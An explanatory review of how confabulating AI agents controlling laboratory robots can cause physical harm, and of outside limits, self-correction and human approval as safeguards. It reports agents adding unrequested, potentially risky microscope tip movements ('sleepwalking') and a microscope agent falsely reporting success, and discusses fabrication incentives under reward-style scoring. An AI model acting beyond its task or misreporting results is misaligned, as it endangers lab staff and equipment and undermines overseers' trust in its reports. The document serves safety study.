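# Accidental physical harm from confabulating AI agents in automated laboratories

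## How AI agents run laboratory equipment and how their errors become physical

AI agents now plan experiments, send commands to laboratory robots and write up the results. An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps, calls tools to carry them out and acts on what the tools return. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) lists operating automated laboratories among the tasks such agents can do, along with searching the literature and planning syntheses. An agent connected to laboratory equipment has physical control, meaning that it can make the equipment move, heat or dispense. If the agent makes something up, it may accidentally cause a spill or break an instrument, as well as write something false.

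Automated laboratories are older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first AI system that directly controlled laboratory equipment to 1990. King's own research later produced two robots, Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them, and Eve, which screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery. King traces the self-driving laboratory back to Eve. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software interprets the results to choose the next ones. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments submitted over the internet by remote users. Ginkgo Bioworks opened one in Boston on 2 March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Much of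 the work in automated laboratories is done by liquid handlers, robots that draw up and dispense measured volumes of liquid, often into plastic plates with 96 or 384 small wells. Each device also needs a driver, the software that turns general commands into instructions for that machine.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) introduced Coscientist, an early system that put a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, in charge of this equipment. Its planning model could search the web, run Python code, look up technical documentation or run an experiment. It first used a liquid handler for harmless drawing exercises with coloured liquids, such as filling every other row of a plate or making a red cross. It then planned two standard coupling reactions and wrote the robot's code for them, and chemical analysis found the intended products. People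 still carried the plates between machines. By 2026, Ginkgo was letting conference visitors type requests in plain language while its robots ran dozens of experiments at once (Scientific American, *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*).

### From request to report

One harmless experiment shows how an AI model can be connected to laboratory equipment. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the task of making a protein more cheaply in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The protein is a standard test case because it glows green. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, needs no living cells. Robots mix an extract of broken-open bacteria with a DNA template, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein. Over six months and 480 plates, the cost fell to $422 a gram, compared with $698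 in the best earlier report. GPT-5 was connected to the laboratory through several layers of software and a good deal of manual work, and it received very little information about what happened there. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in its announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that frontier models "can now connect directly to lab automation".

GPT-5 started from a request that contained a goal and a list of the available ingredients, with the concentration and price of each. It could read the list, but could only infer that the liquids in the laboratory matched it. The match was imperfect because some ingredients tended to come out of solution. Ginkgo's staff later changed the stocks to reduce this.

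GPT-5 then designed the plates. Each held 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. In the first round it had no earlier results, so the designs drew entirely on its training. GPT-5 had the full design available, since it had just written it, but whether any given mixture would make protein was a prediction.

The design was a structured data file, which a program checked against rules about plate layout, number of copies, available ingredients and permitted volumes. This was a pre-execution check, a test that a command or protocol must pass before any device acts on it. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. A pass is one of the few firmly established facts in the loop, but it shows only that the file obeys the rules someone thought to include.

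Next, custom code turned the file into runs of a protocol, the ordered instructions for an experiment. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols, and GPT-5 specified only what went into each well. One dispenser added the variable ingredients, another added the basic buffer and the bacterial extract, a liquid handler added the DNA, and robotic arms moved the plates. *PUDA* (2026), a software layer for connecting agents to laboratory hardware, divides the work similarly. The agent picks a named command and fills in the parameters, and human-reviewed drivers move the hardware. GPT-5 could not observe the Ginkgo experiments directly. For the first three rounds, it did not receive the record of liquid-handling errors or the real incubation times, which could stretch from the planned 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Smith and colleagues began providing both in the fourth round.

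The sensor reading came from an instrument that shines light on each well and measures the glow. Software compared the brightness with that of wells holding known amounts of protein to calculate a concentration, which was passed to GPT-5. Judging one mixture better than another required a further inference, which was unreliable at first because on some early plates the spread among copies of the same mixture was more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 produced notes criticising this scatter, the staff adjusted the stock solutions, and the typical spread fell to 17%.

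Finally, GPT-5 wrote laboratory notebook entries with trends, surprises and new hypotheses. The entries read as if their writer had been at the bench, but they were based on a data file. Smith and colleagues recalculated the averages behind some of the conclusions and said the model's explanations were plausible but needed further experiments. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in chemistry never perceive a molecule, only a representation of it, and that a mistake in a line of text can carry over into a calculation and then into a physical experiment.

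### Why a model states a guess as fact

Confabulation, which most of the technical literature calls hallucination, is false or unsupported output that a model states as fact. It differs from misuse, where a person uses the agent to get a dangerous result they want, and from deliberate deception. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, reserves the term deliberate deception for failures in which a model represents a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and acts on that difference. Confabulation does not require the model to represent such a difference. A single false line in a notebook will rarely show whether confabulation or deception produced it, so proving deception requires more evidence than the error itself.

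The explanation that has drawn the most argument comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It has a part for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate the job of producing valid statements to the job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter, since one can look at whether it gives a statement more or less than some threshold probability. They prove that

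error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among the plausible ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining ordinarily keeps δ small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state false ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

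Much of what an agent needs to know in a laboratory can't be worked out from general chemistry, such as the exact name of a command or the concentration of the stock solution on a particular shelf. Coscientist, which uses GPT-4, had to control a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data was collected. It wrote code with the wrong name for one of the module's functions. It then consulted the documentation and corrected the name, and the protocol ran.

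The second part of the explanation is the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Developers judge models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Ideally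 the penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but Kalai and colleagues regard this as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a difficulty for laboratory work, where the harm from a wrong number can range from a wasted well of sugar solution to a ruined instrument.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account entirely in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that confabulation follows from the models' architecture. In their view, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, continues text coherently but cannot detect when it departs from the facts. Better scoring would change the style of its guesses without removing the cause of confabulation. They say that only an outside system that checks claims and forces the model to abstain can remove the errors, and they report that their system of this kind prevented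 all false answers on their test data.

The stronger half of this argument looks overstated. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and a model can learn to produce it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence of usable internal signals, from work in which larger models estimated their own confidence reasonably accurately on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues add that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know", though it would be of little use for designing experiments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, in which basic limits guarantee some confabulation and bad scoring amplifies it. Whichever view is right, current models confabulate, which is enough to justify outside checks.

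Naboulsi tested the incentive account experimentally with fabricated citations, using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and some trained further. Further training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. The change in fabrication when citations were requested was also 47.8 percentage points higher in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones. However, the rise was not concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, and simple obedience to the instruction could explain the pattern. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The models were also smaller than those that now run laboratories. The finding about requests still matters for the design of agents' reporting forms, because a box marked "measured yield" is also a request, and a model may fill it in even if no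 measurement was made.

### Three errors and the harm they can do

Confabulation in a laboratory takes three main forms, which cause harm in different ways: an invented protocol, a wrong reagent or quantity, and a false report of success.

An invented protocol contains a procedure, step or command with no basis in fact. In the mildest case, the command does not exist, like Coscientist's wrong function name, and the robot's software refuses it. Invented protocols that the equipment can carry out are more dangerous. If the agent leaves out a washing step, one sample contaminates the next and both are lost. If it plans an arm movement through a space where a rack stands, the arm hits the rack. If it omits a cooling period, whoever opens the vessel may be burned. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, lists steps in the wrong order and outdated safety knowledge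 among the faults to expect in model-written protocols.

An agent can specify the wrong reagent or quantity in an otherwise sound procedure. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which left the wells of one plate with only glucose and ribose. They made no protein, and the only loss was that plate. Smith and colleagues found one other flawed design among the 480, which overfilled the wells. Both errors were harmless because the volumes were tiny and the ingredients benign. The same kind of error on a larger scale could flood a deck and short-circuit the instrument under it, and a mix-up between two bottles could combine substances that release heat or a toxic gas. The size of the agent's mistake is a poor predictor of the harm, which depends mostly on what is in the vessel and how much energy the device can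 deliver.

A false success report is an agent's false statement that a step or an experiment was done or worked. Any harm comes later, when somebody relies on the statement. For example, a technician may open an enclosure because the log records that the gas has been flushed out, or a colleague may throw away the original sample because the log records that the copy is in the freezer. The agent may also rely on its own report. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which the instrument at first could not distinguish the intended product from a by-product of the same mass. The system treated the step as a success and carried on, so every later command was based on a false belief about what was in the flask, and the result was a complex mixture. This was a scientific failure that hurt nobody, and the instrument's limitation was as much to blame as the software.

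*Safe-SDL* describes two ways errors spread between an AI model and the laboratory. In a "cognitive-to-kinetic" cascade, an error in the model's output becomes a physical motion or a chemical reaction. In a "sensing-to-cognition" cascade, a faulty sensor gives the system a false picture of the laboratory, and the system bases its next plan on it. A false success report can link the two cascades in a loop. The framework also lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, mistaken materials and breaches of biological containment as incidents that have already happened in self-driving laboratories. It gives no places, dates or sources, so the list is more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for estimating how often they occur.

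### A command can be well formed and still dangerous

*Safe-SDL* uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a command that is correct as code and a command that is safe to carry out. Software is good at checking that a command exists, that a number is of the right type and that the device is free. These checks don't identify the liquid or predict what will happen when it mixes with another one.

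A person can be told to move a small volume of liquid from one vessel to another in a single instruction. The robot in *Safe-SDL*'s example needs six movements: forward along the x, y and z axes to reach the liquid, then back along z, y and x. The tip has to rise out of the vessel before it moves sideways, or it will hit the wall, but each movement is a valid command in any order. Each also has its own speed, acceleration and limits of travel, which the plain-language instruction doesn't specify, so somebody has to teach these to the system or build them into the hardware.

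Another of the framework's examples is a less visible error in chemistry. An AI planner orders the system to add a catalyst all at once, when adding it drop by drop would let the cooling keep up. This could cause a runaway reaction, which heats up faster than the equipment can remove the heat. Checking the catalyst's name or total amount would not reveal the error.

The remedy is to add more physical constraints to the rules. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that encodes container volumes, clearances, maximum shaking speeds and chemical compatibility, and tests each plan against them in a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory's current state. Such rules can only cover hazards that someone foresaw. Ginkgo's checking program did not catch the overfilled plate, and the team added a rule against that error afterwards.

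A command can be reported as completed even when the physical step has gone wrong. When Coscientist sent code to Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial cloud laboratory, to analyse a caffeine sample, the code ran successfully, but the results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample. A chemist at the bench might have seen the bubble, and might also smell a leak or feel that a flask is too warm. *Safe-SDL* points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes such a person is present. An agent has only the readings that someone has arranged to send it. In the first three rounds of the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 received protein concentrations, so a leaking dispenser in Boston would have appeared in its data as a low yield, if at all.

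## Three views on what should catch an agent's mistakes

When no chemist is at the bench, something else has to catch a wrong volume or steps in the wrong order. People who build and study automated laboratories hold three main views on what that should be. Some want enforced limits between the model and the equipment, so that a wrong command does no harm. Others expect better agents to find and fix most of their own mistakes, and add that automation keeps people away from hazards. A third group wants people to approve the consequential steps, and wants an agent to pass tests before it gets physical control. Most published proposals combine at least two of these approaches.

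### Limits outside the model

Supporters of outside limits assume that agents will keep making mistakes. A group at Chinese universities and research institutes built *Safe-SDL* on this assumption, so that safety would not "depend solely on the correctness of AI-generated plans". The group's main reason is the Syntax-to-Safety Gap, which it attributes to the models' lack of causal understanding of physical processes. Engineers can't list every mistake a model might make, but they can list many of the states that the equipment must never enter, and most of that list stays valid when the model is replaced.

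*Safe-SDL* turns such a list into an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may run on its own. Let *x* stand for the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms and the contents of each vessel. Each limit becomes a function that must not rise above zero, and the permitted states are

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i}

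For a heater with a maximum temperature, c(x) is the current temperature minus the maximum. The check depends only on where the command would take the equipment, not on the agent's reasons for it. A controller close to the device then compares the agent's command, u_AI, with the commands that would keep the equipment in a safe region, and sends the safe command *u* for which ‖u − u_AI‖² is smallest. This leaves a safe command unchanged and alters an unsafe one as little as possible. But unless the agent learns of the correction, it will write up an experiment at settings the equipment never used.

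*Safe-SDL* stacks these checks so that a harmful command would have to get through several independent layers. The layers are hard to make truly independent because they often read the same records. If the inventory lists the wrong liquid in a bottle, the simulation and the compatibility check both start from that error, and a limit on heat or pressure at the device may be the only check that still helps. Automatic limits also act faster than people. Some methods of making materials heat a sample within milliseconds, which leaves a human supervisor no time to react.

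Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues in Toronto take a similar position in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), arguing that laboratories should achieve autonomy "by defining where an agent may act". Their agent can propose actions but cannot bypass the software that authorises them. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), an earlier perspective from researchers connected to this group, compared these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies, and called for safeguards against accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Anthropic puts enforced safety limits in the drivers of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for connecting agents to equipment.

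Firm limits can also give an agent more freedom. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Duke University let an agent control an experiment on trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms held in place by electric fields. They warn that unchecked code can damage the apparatus, and they want a formal boundary for each operation between what people authorise and what the agent decides. Within that boundary, the agent develops its own experiments without having to choose from ready-made routines.

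The weakness is in what the limits cover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are operational and not chemical. The checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether the proposed experiment is hazardous.

### Agents that correct themselves

Limits can block a bad command but can't replace it with a correct one. Catching a permitted command that draws from the wrong bottle takes some understanding of the experiment's purpose, and the agent may be the only part of the system that has the goal, the plan and the results together. This is the best reason to improve the agent itself.

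Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built a system that translates a scientist's request into instructions for a liquid handler. Their paper, *AutoLabs* (2025), calls the reasoning capacity of agents "the most critical factor for success" and presents self-correction as a route to reliability in high-stakes work. In PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), Panapitiya describes such agents as "reliable, self-correcting partners". Google DeepMind also describes agents as detecting and correcting errors as they work, and lists writing code for robots among their uses. Anthropic expects agents to recover from some hardware errors without anyone stepping in.

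The claim that automation reduces human exposure to hazards is older than AI agents. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) states that automation makes protocols safer, faster and more accurate to execute, and presents an agent with automated validation and error correction. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) explains that enclosed liquid handlers, interlocks (hardware or software blocks that prevent an action while a dangerous condition holds) and sealed enclosures with a controlled atmosphere all reduce accidental contact with hazardous substances. But some of the risk remains because people still set up these systems, supervise them and intervene often. Chemists also still do many hazardous tasks by hand.

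The most persuasive argument for capable agents is that each fault an agent clears by itself gives people one fewer reason to open the enclosure. An agent that sometimes errs inside a sealed enclosure could be safer overall than a tired chemist who rarely errs at an open bench.

The argument is serious, but it depends largely on the enclosure. A sealed box would protect the people outside equally well if a fixed script ran the robot. An agent adds protection only if it means people have to go in less often. It could also mean they go in more often, for example if a confabulated step leaves a mixture that nobody can identify and someone has to clean it up. Settling the question would require accident rates for manual work, scripted automation and agents on comparable tasks.

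Self-correction can fail because the model may repeat its false assumption when it reviews its own work. If it assumed the wrong concentration when it wrote a protocol, it may assume the same concentration when it checks the arithmetic, and the arithmetic will be right. A fresh measurement or an independent record could expose an assumption that the model may miss when it rereads the protocol.

### Human approval and earned control

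*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Yale University, the US National Library of Medicine and elsewhere, makes the fullest case for putting people first. It argues that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". The paper uses "AI scientists" to mean autonomous systems with scientific skills and tools, from databases to robotic equipment. It accepts that autonomy makes research more productive but argues that this doesn't justify serious new risks.

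They classify the risks by user intent, scientific domain and impact. The classification by intent separates malicious requests, including those a user splits into innocent-looking parts, from legitimate tasks with unintended consequences. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational risks, plus those of emerging technologies. Physical risks include equipment malfunctions and injuries from robots. The impact can fall on the natural environment, human health or the socioeconomic environment. Every event can be classified in all three ways, and the categories can overlap. For example, if an agent misreads a label and two liquids release an irritating gas, the intent is benign, the domain is chemical and the impact is on human health.

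The classification matters because different causes need different defences. Screening users for bad intent would not catch the misread label. Tang and colleagues complain that existing safety benchmarks for scientific agents mostly test whether a model refuses malicious requests, which reveals little about how it handles a legitimate task with a hidden hazard.

Next they describe the vulnerabilities in five parts of an agent. The base model produces plausible falsehoods and reasons poorly about complex scientific arguments. The planning module may overlook long-term risks or get stuck repeating a failed step. The action module calls tools without adequate supervision, often with no information about how they work internally. A wrong command to an external tool, such as a robotic arm, can cause a spill or a reaction. The memory and knowledge module may lack specialist safety knowledge, draw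 on unreliable sources or receive poor feedback from its surroundings. They conclude that checking an agent's answers is not enough. They want to move from "output safety" to "behavioral safety", which means judging sequences of actions in context, because a step that is harmless in one experiment can be dangerous in another.

Their remedy has three connected parts:

- Human regulation covers developers and users. Developers would need certification, as car makers do, and users would need training and a licence, as drivers do. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research in the way that ethics boards review clinical studies.
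- Agent alignment means training agents on the way experts actually work, including the order in which they do things. Tang and colleagues note that scientists publish plenty of results but few structured records of their actions. An agent would start with restricted, low-risk tasks and get a wider scope as it met safety measures.
- Agent regulation and environmental feedback covers what the agent may do and what it learns from the result. Agents would rehearse in simulation, and separate "critic" models would review their output. Actions with too little supporting data would need an expert's validation. One option is for a committee of human experts to approve each request that involves a critical tool.

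Until such measures mature, Tang and colleagues recommend closer expert supervision and limiting autonomous operation to well-understood, lower-risk settings. They concede that thorough checks slow the system down and may rule out some real-time uses. As a compromise, they propose using pre-validated responses for urgent safety decisions and slower deliberation for decisions with longer-term consequences.

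Tang and colleagues expect unintended safety problems to become more likely and harder to detect as AI systems become more intelligent, which contradicts the hope that better agents will be safer. Their reasons are that models can learn unwanted behaviour from badly specified training goals, and can give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. These are good reasons to distrust an agent's account of itself, but they don't show that a stronger model will make more mistakes with reagents or volumes. On ordinary arithmetic, the opposite seems more likely. They also say that their analysis does not currently apply to robustly designed systems with comprehensive safety measures, so it is unclear how many working laboratories it does apply to.

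*Safe-SDL* gives a more specific rule for when an agent earns more control. It defines six levels of autonomy, from manual operation at level 0 to full independence at level 5, which it describes as out of reach for present systems. At level 2, a person continuously monitors the agent. To reach level 3, where the agent works alone within strict limits, the system must typically complete hundreds of operations without an incident. If an incident occurs, the system automatically returns to a lower level.

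A clean record of that length is limited evidence of safety. If an agent completes *n* similar and independent runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, so a laboratory that runs 30 experiments a day could still have an incident every three or four days. The record is more useful for ruling out frequent small failures than rare severe ones.

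### Where the views meet and where they part

The proposals overlap. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists human review before execution among the PNNL system's guardrails.

| Proposal | Limits outside the model | The agent's own corrections | People and earned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-SDL* | Checks at several layers, down to the device | New plan after a refusal | Approval of plans, and more autonomy after a clean record |
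| Liu and colleagues | Software that authorises each request | New attempt after a refusal | One approval of the limits for a whole series of measurements |
| Anthropic | Safety limits in the driver | Recovery from some hardware errors | Expert oversight, because the model's physical reasoning is limited |
| Panapitiya and colleagues | Validation against hardware constraints | Repeated self-checks | Human review before execution |
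| Tang and colleagues | A fixed set of permitted actions | Training for risk awareness | Licences, expert committees and gradual autonomy |

The three views disagree about which safeguard to rely on when the others fail. Suppose a pump reports a blocked line overnight, and the agent proposes to raise the pressure. Those who rely on outside limits want the driver to cap the pressure and a relief valve to open if the cap fails. Those who rely on better agents want the agent to compare the reading with a camera image and work out that the sensor is faulty. Those who rely on people want the agent to wait for a technician, even if this ruins the night's run. A laboratory could have all three safeguards, but it would still have to decide whether to run overnight when one is missing.

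Some safeguards are also hard to assign to one view. A critic model is outside the agent, but it is another language model and may have the same knowledge gaps. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before people approve the limits, which would make the human decision depend partly on a model's advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why adding safeguards does not settle the matter. Imagine 1,000 protocols, of which 100 contain a harmful error. If self-checking, outside limits and human review each catch 80% of the errors that reach them, fewer than one error gets to the equipment. But the errors that survive self-checking may be the least obvious ones. If limits and reviewers each catch only 20% of those, about 13 get through. The combined protection depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same errors, so the choice between the views turns on six questions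 of fact:

- How often do errors reach equipment? If they rarely do, and mostly waste reagents, constant human approval is hard to justify. If they often do, so is running overnight without strong limits.
- Do agents notice their own errors? The case for better agents needs them to catch false beliefs about the laboratory as well as slips in formatting or arithmetic.
- Can people believe an agent's reports? An agent that records failed runs as successes will appear to have earned more control.
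- What do outside checks miss? Their value depends on how many harmful commands stay within every written limit, and on whether the sensors and records behind the checks are right.
- What does human approval add? A reviewer may spot a hazard that no rule covers, or may approve a long plan without really reading it. *Safe-SDL* itself warns that too much information wears down an operator's vigilance.
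- Do tests predict behaviour? Earned control makes sense only if good results in a simulation or on low-risk tasks carry over to new reagents, different equipment and later versions of the model.

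## What has gone wrong at real instruments

Nobody publishes a count of how often AI agents' errors reach laboratory equipment. The evidence comes from a handful of studies and pilot projects, mostly reported by the people who built or supplied the agents. The incidents were minor: some spoiled samples, some wasted hours, and a few bad commands that software blocked. They are still useful because they happened on real hardware, where an agent can be wrong about physical objects as well as facts.

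### A hundred tasks on an atomic force microscope

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic of these tests, reported in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The tip sits at the end of a flexible strip, called the cantilever, and the microscope tracks how the strip bends. The operator chooses the cantilever, sets the scanning parameters and then gently lowers the tip. A mistake can damage the instrument or corrupt the data.

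The system, AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), has a planner and two specialised agents. The planner passes the user's request to one of the two agents. The AFM Handler looks up example code in the microscope's documentation, then writes and runs a Python script that moves the instrument. The Data Handler tunes the imaging settings and works out properties such as friction and roughness from the saved images. An agent writes "NEED HELP" when it is stuck, which sends the task to the other agent, or "FINAL ANSWER" to end the experiment. When a script fails, the agent receives the error message and can try again up to 20 times. AILA accepts a script that runs without an error message as the final result, so its self-correction doesn't catch working code that moves the tip to the wrong place.

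The test set, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, which range from changing one setting to taking an image and calculating the surface's roughness. Of these, 69 need more than one tool. Mandal and colleagues class 56 tasks as basic and 44 as advanced. They say every task has to be physically carried out on the microscope, but only 66 use the AFM Handler. Four language models each attempted every task three times. Several researchers checked the results by hand against the logs and the microscope's software.

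GPT-4o did best, with a success rate of 65%. It scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the documentation, but 33.3% on image analysis alone and 23.3% on tasks that combined the two. GPT-3.5 had the lowest overall rate, 32.8%. The paper defines success in two ways. In one place a task counts only if all three attempts succeed, and in another the rate is an average score with half marks for partly correct answers. The first definition is much stricter, so readers should be careful about comparing the 65% with results from other tests. The error count is easier to interpret because it treats each attempt separately. GPT-4o failed in 29% of its attempts, for these reasons:

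| Type of error | Share of GPT-4o's 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Code that did not work | 21.7% |
| Failure to follow the instructions | 5.7% |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 1.3% |
| Wrong tool | 0.3% |

The other models failed more often: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 51.6% of attempts, Llama 3.3 in 60.6% and GPT-3.5 in 66.6%. Claude's most common mistake was to send a task to the wrong agent. This surprised Mandal and colleagues, because Claude had beaten the other models in earlier tests with written questions about materials science.

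Most of GPT-4o's errors were probably the least dangerous kind. Code that won't run usually leaves the microscope where it was, though a script can also fail halfway through a movement. The failures to follow instructions are more worrying. In one case, GPT-4o was asked only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip in ways that Mandal and colleagues describe as potentially risky. In another, it was asked to take an image and calculate the surface friction, and again did more than the task required. Other models behaved in the same way.

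Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour sleepwalking: the agent takes actions, possibly from memory, instead of following the instructions. They compare it to hallucination, which it closely resembles. A model that has seen many scripts in which the tip approaches the surface after a change of cantilever may add the approach unasked. It might add a plausible reference to an essay in much the same way, but the extra line in the script moves a motor.

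The paper reports no damage from sleepwalking, and the final result was sometimes correct. This makes the behaviour harder to catch, because anyone who graded only the answer would have passed those runs. People had to read logs and look at the microscope's software to find the extra actions. The frequency is also uncertain. Mandal and colleagues include sleepwalking in their count of failures to follow instructions, so for GPT-4o they counted it in at most about 17 in 300 attempts.

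The researchers then tried some safeguards. They divided the microscope's operations into general ones, such as setting imaging parameters, choosing the scan area and controlling the tip, and critical ones, such as factory calibration and laser alignment, where even a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They gave AILA documentation only for the general operations and left the critical ones to trained people. System prompts told the agents to stay within the documented code, and AILA could write free-form code only to analyse images. As intended, the revised system failed when asked to install an outside Python library. The researchers considered having a person review risky actions but left this for future work, because waiting for a response would slow the laboratory down.

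These measures protect the calibration, but they probably would not have prevented the sleepwalking. Controlling the tip is a general operation, so AILA still had the code for it. Withholding a manual is also a weaker defence than an interlock, because a model may have learned a command in training or may guess it correctly. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process data at a synchrotron (a source of intense X-rays), criticises AFMBench for having no systematic measure of safety and no classification of consequences. The criticism is fair, because the success rate would count an attempt that leaves the microscope idle and one that drives the tip into the sample as the same kind of failure.

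All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents that laboratories use now. The sleepwalking result may still be more relevant than the coding errors, since an agent can get better at writing code that runs without getting better at stopping when the task is finished.

### Newer models on a related microscope

The closest recent evidence comes from a different instrument, a scanning tunnelling microscope at Boston College. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were put in charge of it. The microscope holds a metal tip so close to a surface that a tiny electric current crosses the gap. The image depends on how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which nobody can see directly. Before measuring, the operator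 has to condition the tip by tapping it on the surface or applying a pulse of voltage, and then take another image to see what happened. The same treatment can sharpen a tip or spoil it. Claude Opus 5 once applied two pulses of the same voltage and length in a row, and the first made the tip worse while the second made it sharp.

A human operator first taught the agent the job, and had to point out that one of its settings changed so gradually that each tap on the surface lasted far longer than the agent had planned. GPT-5.6 Sol then took 71 minutes to condition a tip that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes to condition a different tip. Neither model received further messages from a person. A human expert checked the final images instead of relying on the agents' reports. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, failed under the same conditions that Claude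 Opus 5 had faced. The stronger models are well past the trouble that GPT-4o had with basic scripts, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

Their remaining errors came from things they couldn't see. In one test, the operator bent a tip and loaded it into the microscope without telling the agent. The agent reported that it could resolve the lattice, the regular pattern of atoms that indicates a good tip. The operator checked the image and rejected the claim. The agent carried on until it had tried every available procedure, then stopped. It had noticed current spikes over a perfectly smooth area and attributed them to a second point on the tip, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. The operator then took over and couldn't get a full image of the lattice either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the available readings may not have been enough to identify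 the fault. This excuses the missed diagnosis but not the first report of success, which would have stood if nobody had been checking.

Another fault, this one accidental, was a jam in the motor that moves the tip to new areas. At first nobody told the agent. It noticed that something was odd and guessed that the tip had travelled off the edge of the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it ordered longer moves. Later it realised that the number of steps it ordered did not show how far the tip had moved. The operator then explained the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage, a control the researchers had disabled for the agent as a safety measure. The agent ordered another 6,000 steps, but the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres, so the motor was still jammed. The agent nevertheless finished the task, and the final image passed the expert's check.

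The jam did no lasting harm, but the reasoning behind the longer moves would be dangerous on other equipment. The agent saw little effect, explained it with a false belief about where the tip was, and commanded longer moves. If a heater's temperature sensor had come loose, an agent that reasoned this way would turn up the heat.

In a third run, the agent had found no clean area on the sample after 222 minutes and recommended replacing or mechanically reforming the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder by hand to expose a fresh region, and the agent then succeeded in 29 minutes with a single mild tap. The tip had probably been close to good enough all along, so the agent had probably misdiagnosed the problem, and following its advice would have meant opening up a working instrument unnecessarily.

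### Bubbles in a protein assay

A pilot at the biotechnology company Genentech was similar but involved liquids. Genentech was an early partner for the Model Hardware Standard, and Anthropic included its account in an announcement on 27 August 2026. The researchers wanted Claude to automate a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample, which needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work in sequence. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the Italian technology company noze, Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a protein solution, using an expert's transfers on the same plate as the benchmark. Claude arrived at speeds that Genentech's automation specialists considered reasonable, and it recovered unaided when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect the liquid.

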